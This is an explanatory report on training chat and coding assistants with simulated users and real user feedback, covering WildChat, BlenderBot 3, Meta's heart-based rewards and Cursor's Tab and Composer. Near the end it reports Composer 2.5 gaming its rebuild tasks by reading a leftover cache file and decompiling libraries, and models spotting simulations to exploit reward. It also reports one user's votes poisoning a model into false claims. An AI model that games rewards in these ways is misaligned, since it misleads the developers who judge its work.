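The user study left out the two better versions of role-play, but Suh and colleagues compared all four simulators on WildBench. This test consists of 1,024 difficult requests from WildChat conversations that they had kept out of training. Each request comes with a checklist of about 11 items that a good reply should satisfy. Three models that played no part in the training checked the replies against these checklists.

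| Simulator used in training | Checklist items satisfied | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with real openings and varied manners | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Starting basic role-play with real opening messages added 3 points, more than a third of its 7.9-point gap to the fine-tuned simulator. The remaining 4.9 points come from how the simulated user behaves after the first message. The openings may therefore also explain some of the preference people showed in the user study. Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant of this size with each simulator, but the order was the same in a repeat with a model half as large.

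The WildBench requests come from the same website as the fine-tuned simulator's training data, which may favour that simulator. The user study avoids this problem because its participants came from elsewhere, but it covered only writing, where the choice of simulator seems to matter most. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's lead over basic role-play was 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but there was no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success there depends mainly on solving the problem correctly, and that a more realistic simulated user does little to teach this.

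Using a more capable model to role-play the user did not significantly improve the assistant. Assistants trained with newer role-play models of 14 and 32 billion parameters satisfied 57.5% and 59.2% of checklist items, compared with 57.7% for the original role-play model. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, assistants satisfied 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%, and only the step to 32 billion was a clear improvement. A more capable model may write more fluently without writing more like a user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model learns more from the same human messages.

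### Testing assistants with unfamiliar simulators

An assistant can also learn habits that work only with the simulator it trained against. To check for this, Suh and colleagues paired each assistant with every simulator, plus a new one fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations, most of which were with newer versions of ChatGPT. The table gives the average scores from the judges used in training, rescaled to 100.

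| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with role-play, real openings and varied manners | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with real openings and varied manners | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

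Training with basic role-play raised the assistant's score by 20 points when it was tested with the same simulator, but by only 12 with either fine-tuned simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gained 20 to 22 points with all four simulators. Suh and colleagues also found that its lead over an assistant trained on role-play with real openings grew with each turn in conversations with the fine-tuned simulator, but stayed about the same with the role-played one.

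These scores still overstate the benefit to people. Basic role-play training gained 12 points even with realistic simulated users, yet people had no preference for the resulting assistant. The assistants had learned to raise the same judges' scores, so some of the gain probably reflects those judges' preferences. Testing with an unfamiliar simulator is therefore useful for detecting a bad result, but a good result still needs checking with people.

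Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, tested assistants only with simulated users, not with people. They trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations, including 2,155 in which people had written down why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. They then trained it further on 13 difficult behaviours, such as adding requirements late or refusing to answer a clarifying question. Assistants trained against this simulator did better than assistants trained against GPT-5.5 with all nine simulators that were new to them, scoring 29.5 on average compared with 26.1.

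*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up at Google, found much smaller differences between simulators. Its 1.5-billion-parameter assistant initially satisfied 28.8% of WildBench's checklist items. This rose to 39.8% after training with role-play and real openings, and to 40.6% after training with a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat. For the same starting model, Suh and colleagues had found 37.8% and 42.9%, respectively. The Google simulators had only 4 billion parameters, which may have limited what fine-tuning could add, and the two studies used different judges. The advantage of a fine-tuned simulator may therefore depend heavily on the training setup.

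Role-play can also produce assistants that help people in other settings. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes UserRL, a project that used role-played users to train an open model on tasks such as travel planning and persuasion. The trained model outperformed commercial ones, and tests with real people confirmed the result.

### How the User-Sim Index compares simulators with people

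In the study of airline and shop customers, Zhou and colleagues combined six comparisons into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. Four concern behaviour: how customers write, how they give out information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react when something goes wrong. Each of these consists of several simple measurements, such as the percentage of messages with polite wording. If a measurement is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

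score = 100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

A score of 100 means that GPT-4o and people had equal values. GPT-4o scores 48 for polite wording, which it used about three times as often as people did, and 7 for short messages, which it almost never wrote.

The fifth part compares how often the assistant succeeds with the simulator and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares ratings of the finished conversations. The index is the plain average of all six parts. The table shows the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, alongside two others. The scores for people measure how closely separate groups of participants matched one another.

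| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Assistant's success | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

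None of the 31 simulators came close to the human score of 92.7, and more capable models did not reliably score higher. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.7, both well below the older GPT-4o. Suh and colleagues similarly found that stronger models did not make role-play more useful for training.

The index compares averages, so a simulator could match people's overall rate of complaints while complaining at the wrong moments. The measure of reactions to errors counts certain words and phrases in all messages, including those that don't follow an error. The index is better suited to ranking simulators than to showing that any one is realistic.

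### Why cooperative simulators inflate success

The conversations show how a simulated customer can make an assistant's job easier. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. The human playing the customer wrote fragments such as "Daiki Johnson 80273" and gave details only when asked, and the task took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, confirmed which item and payment method it meant, and finished in three. In another task, the assistant found the wrong flight booking. The human replied "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised for the confusion and told the assistant to add three bags to that booking anyway.

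A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect on success rates. Suppose the online shop's assistant completes 80% of returns once it has all the details it needs. Simulated customers always provide them, so it succeeds 80% of the time. Real customers leave something out in half of all conversations, and the assistant asks for it only 60% of the time. If it fails whenever it doesn't ask, its success rate with people is

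0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.6 · 0.8 = 0.64

Now suppose the assistant learns to ask for missing details 90% of the time. Its success rate rises to 76% with real customers but stays at 80% with simulated ones, so reinforcement learning with the simulated customers does not reward asking. These customers make the test too easy and also give the assistant no practice in asking for details, which is the practice it most needs.

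Real customers may also have standards they never mention. Phan and colleagues had a language model look for difficult behaviour in their 2,155 annotated conversations. The most common kind, at about 41% of cases, was judging a reply by a preference the person hadn't stated. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated customer cannot abandon its goal, so an assistant that would have driven a real customer away can still finish the task.

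Newer models playing the customer may inflate success rates even more. Phan and colleagues report that an assistant built on GPT-5.5 completed 82.4% to 84.4% of these airline and shop tasks when three recent models played the customer, and 63.6% when people did. But Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% for an older assistant, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the difference comes from the better assistant.

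### Why better instructions are not enough

Zhou and colleagues tested one remedy, telling the simulator to behave less helpfully, and got mixed results. They instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. Over 50 tasks, polite wording fell from 44% of messages to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. They call this a small first test and say better instructions might still work.

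*AutoSim* (2026) found a similar limit for simulated users of a search assistant. The simulated users averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Instructions to be terse and examples of real messages changed averages like these, but a classifier could still easily tell simulated sessions from real ones. Only changing the model's weights closed the gap.

One cause is the training that turns a language model into an assistant. It rewards clear, complete and agreeable writing, which makes the model worse at playing someone who is vague or annoyed. In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided this by starting from a model without this training. They trained it on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public collections, then used reinforcement learning on particular simulation tasks. The resulting 8-billion-parameter simulator scored 93.2 on the index's measure of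 reactions to errors, almost the same as the 93.5 for people.

Data from real users is not enough if it comes from a different setting. UserLM-8B learned from WildChat users, much like the simulator that worked well for Suh and colleagues, yet its index of 62.0 is lower than those of most role-playing models. It sometimes began a conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. It was trained on open-ended chats with brief goals, while the airline and shop tasks require a customer to follow detailed instructions about bookings, payments and preferences. Suh and colleagues expect their own simulator to have similar trouble on these tasks. The online shop would need conversations with its own customers, or at least with customers of similar shops.

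### When reward rises only on synthetic responses

Developers can also train the simulator itself on synthetic responses instead of collecting human ones. Wu and Khatua's *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* describes a month of attempts to do this for HumanLM, a Stanford project to simulate users. One test used a Reddit post asking whether politics and social media were ruining people's lives. With simple instructions, a language model gave a balanced answer. With better instructions, it took a side but gave much the same reasons each time. Real users also mocked the question, described their feelings or analysed how Reddit had become political.

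Wu and Khatua then trained two simulators by reinforcement learning, one on 10,000 synthetic responses and the other on about 10,000 real ones. The reward measured how similar in meaning a simulator's response was to the one in the data. The reward rose steadily on the synthetic set but barely moved on the real set, although the algorithm and amount of compute were the same.

Their explanation is that language models can easily predict one another's writing. They measured the average log-probability that a separate model, Qwen3-8B, assigned to each word piece, where a higher average means more predictable text. Text by GPT-4o-mini scored about as high as Qwen3-8B's own writing, while human responses scored much lower and varied much more. A simulator can therefore earn reward on synthetic data by producing the kind of text it already tends to write, but to match real responses it has to produce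 text that language models rarely write.

This is a blog report of one setup, and Wu and Khatua limit their conclusion to it. The reward may also be a poor measure of progress on real data. If ten people answer a post in ten different ways, even a perfect simulator will usually write something unlike the one answer chosen for comparison. The reward could then stay flat while the simulator's range of responses became more realistic.

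Models can learn from real messages by imitation. When Suh and colleagues fine-tuned their simulator on real users' messages, its perplexity on human messages it had not trained on fell from 7.4 to 4.2. Lower perplexity means better predictions. The HumanLM result is a good reason to test any training method on real responses before trusting it, but it doesn't show that real responses are too varied to learn from.

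### What real data adds when it trains the simulator

A developer with real conversations could also use them to train the assistant directly. Suh and colleagues tried this with WildChat. They stopped recorded conversations at each user message, had the assistant write the next reply, and rewarded it using scores from the same judges. On WildBench, this assistant satisfied 61.0% of checklist items, while the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator satisfied 61.5%. It won 49.3% of comparisons between the two. So on this test, the real data helped about as much whether it was used to train the assistant or the simulator. The directly trained assistant also beat all the assistants trained with role-play, which suggests that recorded conversations with real people were better practice than live ones with an unrealistic simulated user.

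The simulator's advantage over recorded conversations is in longer exchanges. A recorded user replied to what ChatGPT wrote, so the recording doesn't show how that person would have replied to something else. An assistant trained on single replies therefore gets no reward for a good question whose benefit comes two messages later. A fine-tuned simulator can respond to new replies, so the assistant can learn from their consequences. In full conversations with five different simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 higher than the one trained on recorded conversations. WildBench tests only one reply per task, so it can't measure this advantage, and the user study did not compare the two assistants.

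The synthetic share does not capture this use of real data. In a five-turn conversation that starts with a real message, four of the user's five messages are synthetic, so s = 0.8 for the user's side. This share is the same whether the simulator is role-playing or fine-tuned on real data, but the fine-tuned simulator gave better results.

In the simple model that Li and Zou analysed, the lasting error of joint training is proportional to s² · Δ², where s is the synthetic share of the mixture and Δ is the gap between synthetic and real answers. Developers can add real examples to the mixture, which lowers s, or use them to improve the simulator, which lowers Δ. Halving Δ cuts the lasting error to a quarter, even if s stays at 0.8. Conversations are far more complicated than this model, but it shows why a developer might use scarce real data to improve the simulator.

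The gap can widen again as the assistant improves. Suh and colleagues trained against a simulator that had learned from people talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. A new assistant may lead conversations into situations missing from that data, where the simulator's replies become unrealistic and the assistant can learn to exploit them. They propose starting from points throughout real conversations and simulating only a few turns from each, although this makes it harder for the assistant to learn strategies that take more turns to work. They also propose releasing the assistant, collecting new conversations and retraining the simulator on them, which brings back some of the cost of human data that simulation was meant to avoid.

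## Chatbots that learn from recorded conversations with real users

In August 2022, Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a website and planned to keep improving it by retraining it on its conversations with the public. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Shuster, Xu and colleagues argue that paying people to chat with a model doesn't scale, and that the resulting conversations may not reflect what real users care about. Visitors could give each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and choose a reason for a thumbs down, such as "nonsensical" or "rude". Meta planned to retrain the model later in large batches rather than update it as people talked to it, which left time to filter the data.

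The danger of learning from the public was already clear in 2016, when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Many of BlenderBot 3's users were also unhelpful. Paid workers who reviewed a sample of users' messages judged 31% of them bad, and 42% of those rude or inappropriate.

### Telling helpful users from trolls

A companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), tested ways to remove bad feedback before training. The researchers trained a small model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 labelled messages. People wrote the messages, but simulated users labelled them. In the main test, half of these users were helpers who labelled everything correctly, and the other half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

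To find suspicious labels, the researchers split the data into parts. For each part, they trained a model on the other parts and compared its predictions with the users' labels. They could then remove each label that differed from the prediction, or check how often each user's labels differed.

Suppose two people label ten messages each, and the model disagrees with one label from the first person and eight from the second. Removing only the labels the model disagrees with keeps two from the second person, who is probably a troll. The most successful method removes all ten of that person's labels and the one disputed label from the first. The table shows the final model's error rate, including in a test where trolls sent only subtly unsafe messages and marked them all as safe.

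| Filtering method | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half trolls marking unsafe messages as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all trolls, using the true answers | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Considering users as well as labels cut the error from 31% to 12%. But none of the filters helped against the trolls in the last column, and most made the results worse. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such subtle messages.

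They also tested the idea on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3. Again, considering a user's other messages made it easier to find the bad ones. They did not study repeated rounds of training, in which a model's errors could affect the data for the next version.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, retrained a chatbot once on about 15 weeks of public conversations. Users' reactions were an unreliable guide to quality. Paid workers rated as good 90% of the replies that users liked, 82% of those that got no reaction, and 53% of those that users had marked as nonsensical.

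The researchers therefore combined users' reactions with the workers' ratings to train a reward model and used it to teach the chatbot which replies to give and which to avoid. Evaluators rated 94.4% of the new version's replies as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The result doesn't show how much users' reactions would have helped without the paid ratings.

### Feedback in users' next messages

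People also give feedback when they ask a chatbot to fix or change its answer. WildChat, the collection that Suh and colleagues used to train their user simulator, contains many such messages. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected WildChat's roughly one million conversations by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their chats.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the users' messages into five types.

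| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt at the same request, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

Attempts with feedback make up more than a third of all messages after the first, and 83% of messages after the fifth turn. However, the category is broad. It includes a complaint that an essay was too short, but also a follow-up question about how different social classes in a fictional world view wearing hoods. The user who asked that question may have been happy with the previous answer.

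Language models can also misclassify feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with their own on full conversations. The model found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it labelled as feedback were labelled correctly. Jin and colleagues used a stronger model, but their figure of 26.51% still depends on that model's labels.

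### Two ways to turn conversations into training data

Jin and colleagues developed two methods for training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model. Both methods use a persona, which summarizes in up to five points how a user likes the assistant to respond. A language model writes the persona from the user's past messages. For example, a persona might include a preference for short answers with statistics.

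The first method rewrites an answer after the user complains. If someone asks for an essay and then says it needs more evidence, the model revises the essay. The revision becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. A reward model scores both versions, and the researchers discard any revision that scores lower than the original.

The second method creates preference pairs without needing a complaint. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores them, taking the user's persona into account. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. During training the model keeps generating new answers, so the pairs reflect its current behaviour.

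Both methods then use direct preference optimization with the persona added to the input. The loss is the average over all pairs of

L = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺ | x, p) / π_ref(y⁺ | x, p)) − log(π(y⁻ | x, p) / π_ref(y⁻ | x, p))])

Here x is the conversation so far, p the persona, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected answer. π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability that a fixed copy of the original model gives it. Each ratio measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. The function σ turns the difference between the two logarithms into a number between 0 and 1. The minus sign, missing from Jin and colleagues' printed formula, makes the loss fall as the model comes to favour the preferred answer.

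At the start, both ratios are 1, so the difference is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 1, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. With a smaller β, the probabilities have to change more to reduce the loss by the same amount.

### What the training achieved

Jin and colleagues tested the models on the last five conversations of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original, taking into account the user's persona. The researchers also used two standard tests, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

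| Training | Wins on WildChat test | Length-controlled wins on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Answers rewritten without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Answers rewritten after the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Reward model without persona | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Reward model with persona | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

Knowledge of individual users contributed little to the most striking result, the 77.9% win rate. The same training without personas reached 77.0%, so the personas account for about 1 point of a 57-point gain. The rest comes from training on real requests with a good reward model.

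Information about users mattered more on the WildChat test. Using the complaint added 5.7 points to the win rate, and giving the reward model the persona added 3.4. These gains may be partly due to the test itself, because the judge's personas and the training personas came from the same instructions.

Ten people each compared answers at 50 points in these conversations. They preferred the two trained models to the original Llama model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. The comparison didn't include the models trained without complaints or personas, so it doesn't show whether people notice the benefit of those additions.

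Jin and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

- **Filtering:** without quality filtering, rewriting improved scores by only 2.5 points on the WildChat test and 3.3 on the standard tests. With filtering, they report gains of 23.4 and 17.7 points.
- **Rejected answers:** training on preferred and rejected answers together worked better than imitating the preferred ones alone.
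- **Variety of users:** conversations from 1,268 people taught the model more than the same amount of data from ten people.

Complaints were of little use until a reward model chose which revisions to keep, so the chatbot was learning from the reward model's preferences as well as from users.

For reasoning, the researchers trained a model on conversations about mathematics. Its average score on four tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning rose from 26.5 to 31.8. This suggests that feedback about one subject can help with others. But they didn't report results for a model trained on solutions rewritten without the feedback, so it's unclear how much the feedback contributed to the gain.

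### What was real in the experiment

Much of the training data was synthetic, although the requests came from real people.

| Part of the data | Rewriting after complaints | Reward model with persona | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Real | Real | From a collection of problems |
| Assistant's answers | Written by Llama | Written by Llama | Model-written solutions and revisions |
| Feedback | Real message to ChatGPT | Score from a reward model | Simulated comment |

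Jin and colleagues replaced all of ChatGPT's answers with new ones by Llama to avoid training on the output of OpenAI's models. If a WildChat user complained that an essay was too short, the complaint was about ChatGPT's essay and may not apply to the Llama essay it was supposed to improve.

In the mathematics conversations, a simulated user pointed to the first wrong step without correcting it. This was possible because human annotators had already checked every step of the solutions. Real users would often miss the error or point to the wrong step.

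Another weakness of the personas is that WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled version of their internet address. Several people can share an address, and one person's address can change. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which uses these scrambled addresses to link conversations in a larger version of WildChat, advises caution about results for individual users.

The data also stayed fixed, with no feedback from users of the improved model to shape the next version. Cursor does use such feedback, and retrains its coding models within hours. Jin and colleagues expect this kind of loop to bring major gains, but their experiment doesn't test that.

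### Learning from the answers users saw

A later method avoids the mismatch between complaints and answers. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, kept the answers that WildChat users had actually seen. They don't rewrite an answer or score it with a reward model. Instead, they measure how the user's next message changes the probability that the model gives each word of the answer:

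A = log(probability with the next message in view / probability without it)

Training makes words with a positive A more likely and words with a negative A less likely. For example, a user might ask for only "yes" or "no" and object when the assistant adds an explanation. The model assigns the words of the explanation a lower probability once the objection is in its context, so their A is negative and training makes them less likely. If the user changes the subject instead, A stays close to zero and training changes the model little.

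They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations selected because they contained feedback. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on difficult mathematics and coding requests rose from 14.0 to 15.5. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, the win rate still rose to 50.7%, but the score on difficult requests fell to 13.4. The method may need less filtering than rewriting does, because an irrelevant message has almost no effect, whereas rewriting can turn any message into a new preferred answer.

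Training the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate the recorded answers cut its win rate from 37.9% to 18.9%, probably because many of the answers came from older, weaker models. Real conversations can still contain useful feedback even when their answers are poor examples to copy.

### Misleading praise and hostile votes

Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praise a chatbot for going along with a harmful request, and that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. A developer who rewards every answer that users praise could therefore weaken a model's safety training.

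Using the content of users' complaints to improve training answers made the resulting models better on short test questions, but not on WildBench's longer, more complex ones.

Some users mislead a system on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues showed that retraining a model on one ordinary user's votes could lead it to assert false claims to everyone. Developers therefore have good reason to limit the influence of any single account and to check a retrained model for unexpected changes before release.

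### Consent and privacy

BlenderBot 3 was open only to adults in the United States who accepted terms allowing Meta to release conversations for research. They could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the data, and Meta took steps to remove identifying details. WildChat's users also agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access.

Users who agree to share a conversation have not necessarily agreed to let a company summarise their habits and preferences in a persona. Their messages may also contain personal details that are hard to remove automatically. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 32 products that ask users for feedback and noted that no official standards explain how to make such tools clear and protective of privacy.

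Asking for permission also affects whose conversations a model learns from. People who trade their conversations for free access may differ from paying customers, and people with sensitive problems may be less likely to share their conversations.

### Closing the loop

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used earlier users' reactions to train a reward model that predicts which replies will receive a heart emoji. They then used it, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train models that they tested on real users of Meta's assistant, Meta AI. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. But its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and it wrote "bye" about four times as often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The study covered one round of training, since Han and colleagues didn't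 train a new model on the reactions from the test.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied many rounds of training, but with simulated users. Small models worked on 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that appeared to have succeeded. In online shopping tasks, a separate model judged success from the user's reaction. One version of this judge counted polite thanks after a failure as approval. Three of the five assistants that relied on it collapsed after training on such failures on the first night.

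A more careful judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five assistants trained with it did nearly as well as those trained on the true results. They then slowly got worse, even though few of the attempts they learned from were failures. Kongsilp attributes this to a shortage of examples, since the judge discarded every unclear reaction.

Even a careful judge can accept failed attempts if users don't know whether a task succeeded. In customer-service tasks, simulated customers could see the conversation but not the company's database. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. The online shop would have the same problem if a customer thanked the assistant for a refund that had never gone through.

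## Cursor's coding models, retrained within hours on user reactions

Programmers who work with an AI model leave a record of what was useful when they accept or ignore its suggestions, keep or undo its edits, and complain when a change breaks something. Cursor, a code editor with AI models built in, has used these reactions to retrain two of its models within hours. Tab suggests the next change as a programmer types. Composer is an agent that takes a request in plain words, then reads files, runs commands and edits code. It is the most fully documented commercial example of a model trained first in simulation and then on live use.

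### When a suggestion is worth showing

Tab runs every time a user types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain). It has to learn when to show nothing, because wrong suggestions are distracting and the code sometimes gives no clue to what the programmer will do next.

A separate filter can decide when to show a code suggestion. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a competing product, used one that scored each situation on 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to teach Tab itself when to withhold suggestions, because Tab already has a detailed internal representation of the code.

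In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive average reward only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Developers can set a different threshold t by using a reward of 1 − t for accepted suggestions and −t for rejected ones. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to other places in the code and suggest more changes there.

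The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative and users typed as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 · 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79, and users would accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. Jackson and colleagues did not report how a separate filter would have performed on the same traffic.

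### Why the data has to be fresh

The training method, called policy gradient, makes suggestions that earned a reward more likely and suggestions that lost reward less likely. To raise the average reward J, it changes the model's parameters θ in the direction

∇J(θ) = E[R · ∇ log π_θ(a | s)]

Here s is the current state of the code, a is Tab's action (which can be showing nothing), π_θ(a | s) is the probability that Tab takes that action in state s, and R is the reward. E is an average over the current model's actions, so the formula needs on-policy data. After an update, the existing records show how users reacted to an earlier version of the model.

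Suppose Tab makes suggestions only where users accept 35% of them. Each suggestion earns an average reward of 0.10, so training encourages Tab to suggest more. The next version begins to make suggestions in less predictable code, where users accept only 20% and each suggestion loses 0.05 on average. The old records contain none of these cases, so further training on those records would keep encouraging suggestions even though the average reward might already be falling.

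To get new records, Cursor has to release each version to users. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. This schedule leaves much less time to filter out bad feedback than the large batches Meta planned for BlenderBot 3 would.

### Composer's practice in simulated sessions

Composer has to learn to reason and use tools in simulation before it can learn from users. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says in *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, that people don't use a bad coding model, so they wouldn't give it any feedback.

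The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this stage. The developers started with Kimi K2.5, the Chinese company Moonshot's open model with about a trillion parameters. They continued its pretraining, mostly on code, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on a large set of programming tasks. Each task ran on its own virtual machine with a full development environment. Composer used nearly the same tools as in the real product, and these tools connected to a copy of Cursor's servers.

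Composer tried each task several times, and training favoured the attempts that scored above the group's average. The reward depended on whether the code was correct, concise and well engineered. Smaller rewards and penalties applied to things such as coding style and unfinished to-do lists. The developers added some of these when they noticed bad habits, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments.

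Many training recipes divide each score's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. The Composer team left this step out because it exaggerates trivial differences. Suppose four attempts all solve a task and score 1, 1, 1 and 0.98, with the last losing a little for style. After the division, the last attempt gets −1.73, the same as an attempt that failed completely in a group scoring 1, 1, 1 and 0.

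The reward also included a penalty for effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The effort x combines the amount of text Composer wrote and read with the number of tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, Composer loses 2 points for the first 3 units of effort and another 2 for the 9 units from 15 to 24. The same amount of extra work therefore loses more points on an easy task than on a long one.

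On CursorBench, a test built from real sessions by Cursor's own engineers, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. The requests are shorter and vaguer than those in public tests, with a median length of 390 characters, and the solutions are much longer. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repair, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, barely above the 73.0% Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5, although Kimi scored only 65.1% in Cursor's setup. Much of what Composer learned may therefore be specific to working in Cursor. The CursorBench gain also reflects both the extra pretraining and the simulated practice.

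As training went on, Composer began to solve most of its practice tasks and could learn little more from them. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, the developers used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one type of synthetic task, an agent removes a feature from a real, working program that has a large set of tests. Composer has to rebuild the feature, and the tests determine the reward.

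Composer 2.5 sometimes recovered the missing feature instead of rebuilding it. In one task, it found a leftover cache file and worked out the file's format to read the definition of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cassano adds that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and then try tricks that raise their reward in the simulation. A high score in simulation may therefore overstate how well a model will work for users.

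### From user reactions to a new version

The user is the hardest part of a coding session to simulate. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that any model of the user introduces errors, as the overly polite and cooperative simulators in customer-service tests did. Their alternative is to train on real sessions in a repeating cycle:

1. Collect billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
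2. Turn users' reactions into rewards.
3. Update the model's weights.
4. Run CursorBench and other tests to check that the new version is not significantly worse.
5. Release it to users.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. Users get them through Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

The safety check in the fourth step depends on tests that aren't in the model's training data. Cursor later found that an old copy of its own code had accidentally entered the training data of Grok 4.5, a model it built with SpaceX's AI division. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* acknowledges that this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor hasn't reported the same problem with Composer, but frequent releases leave little time to notice one.

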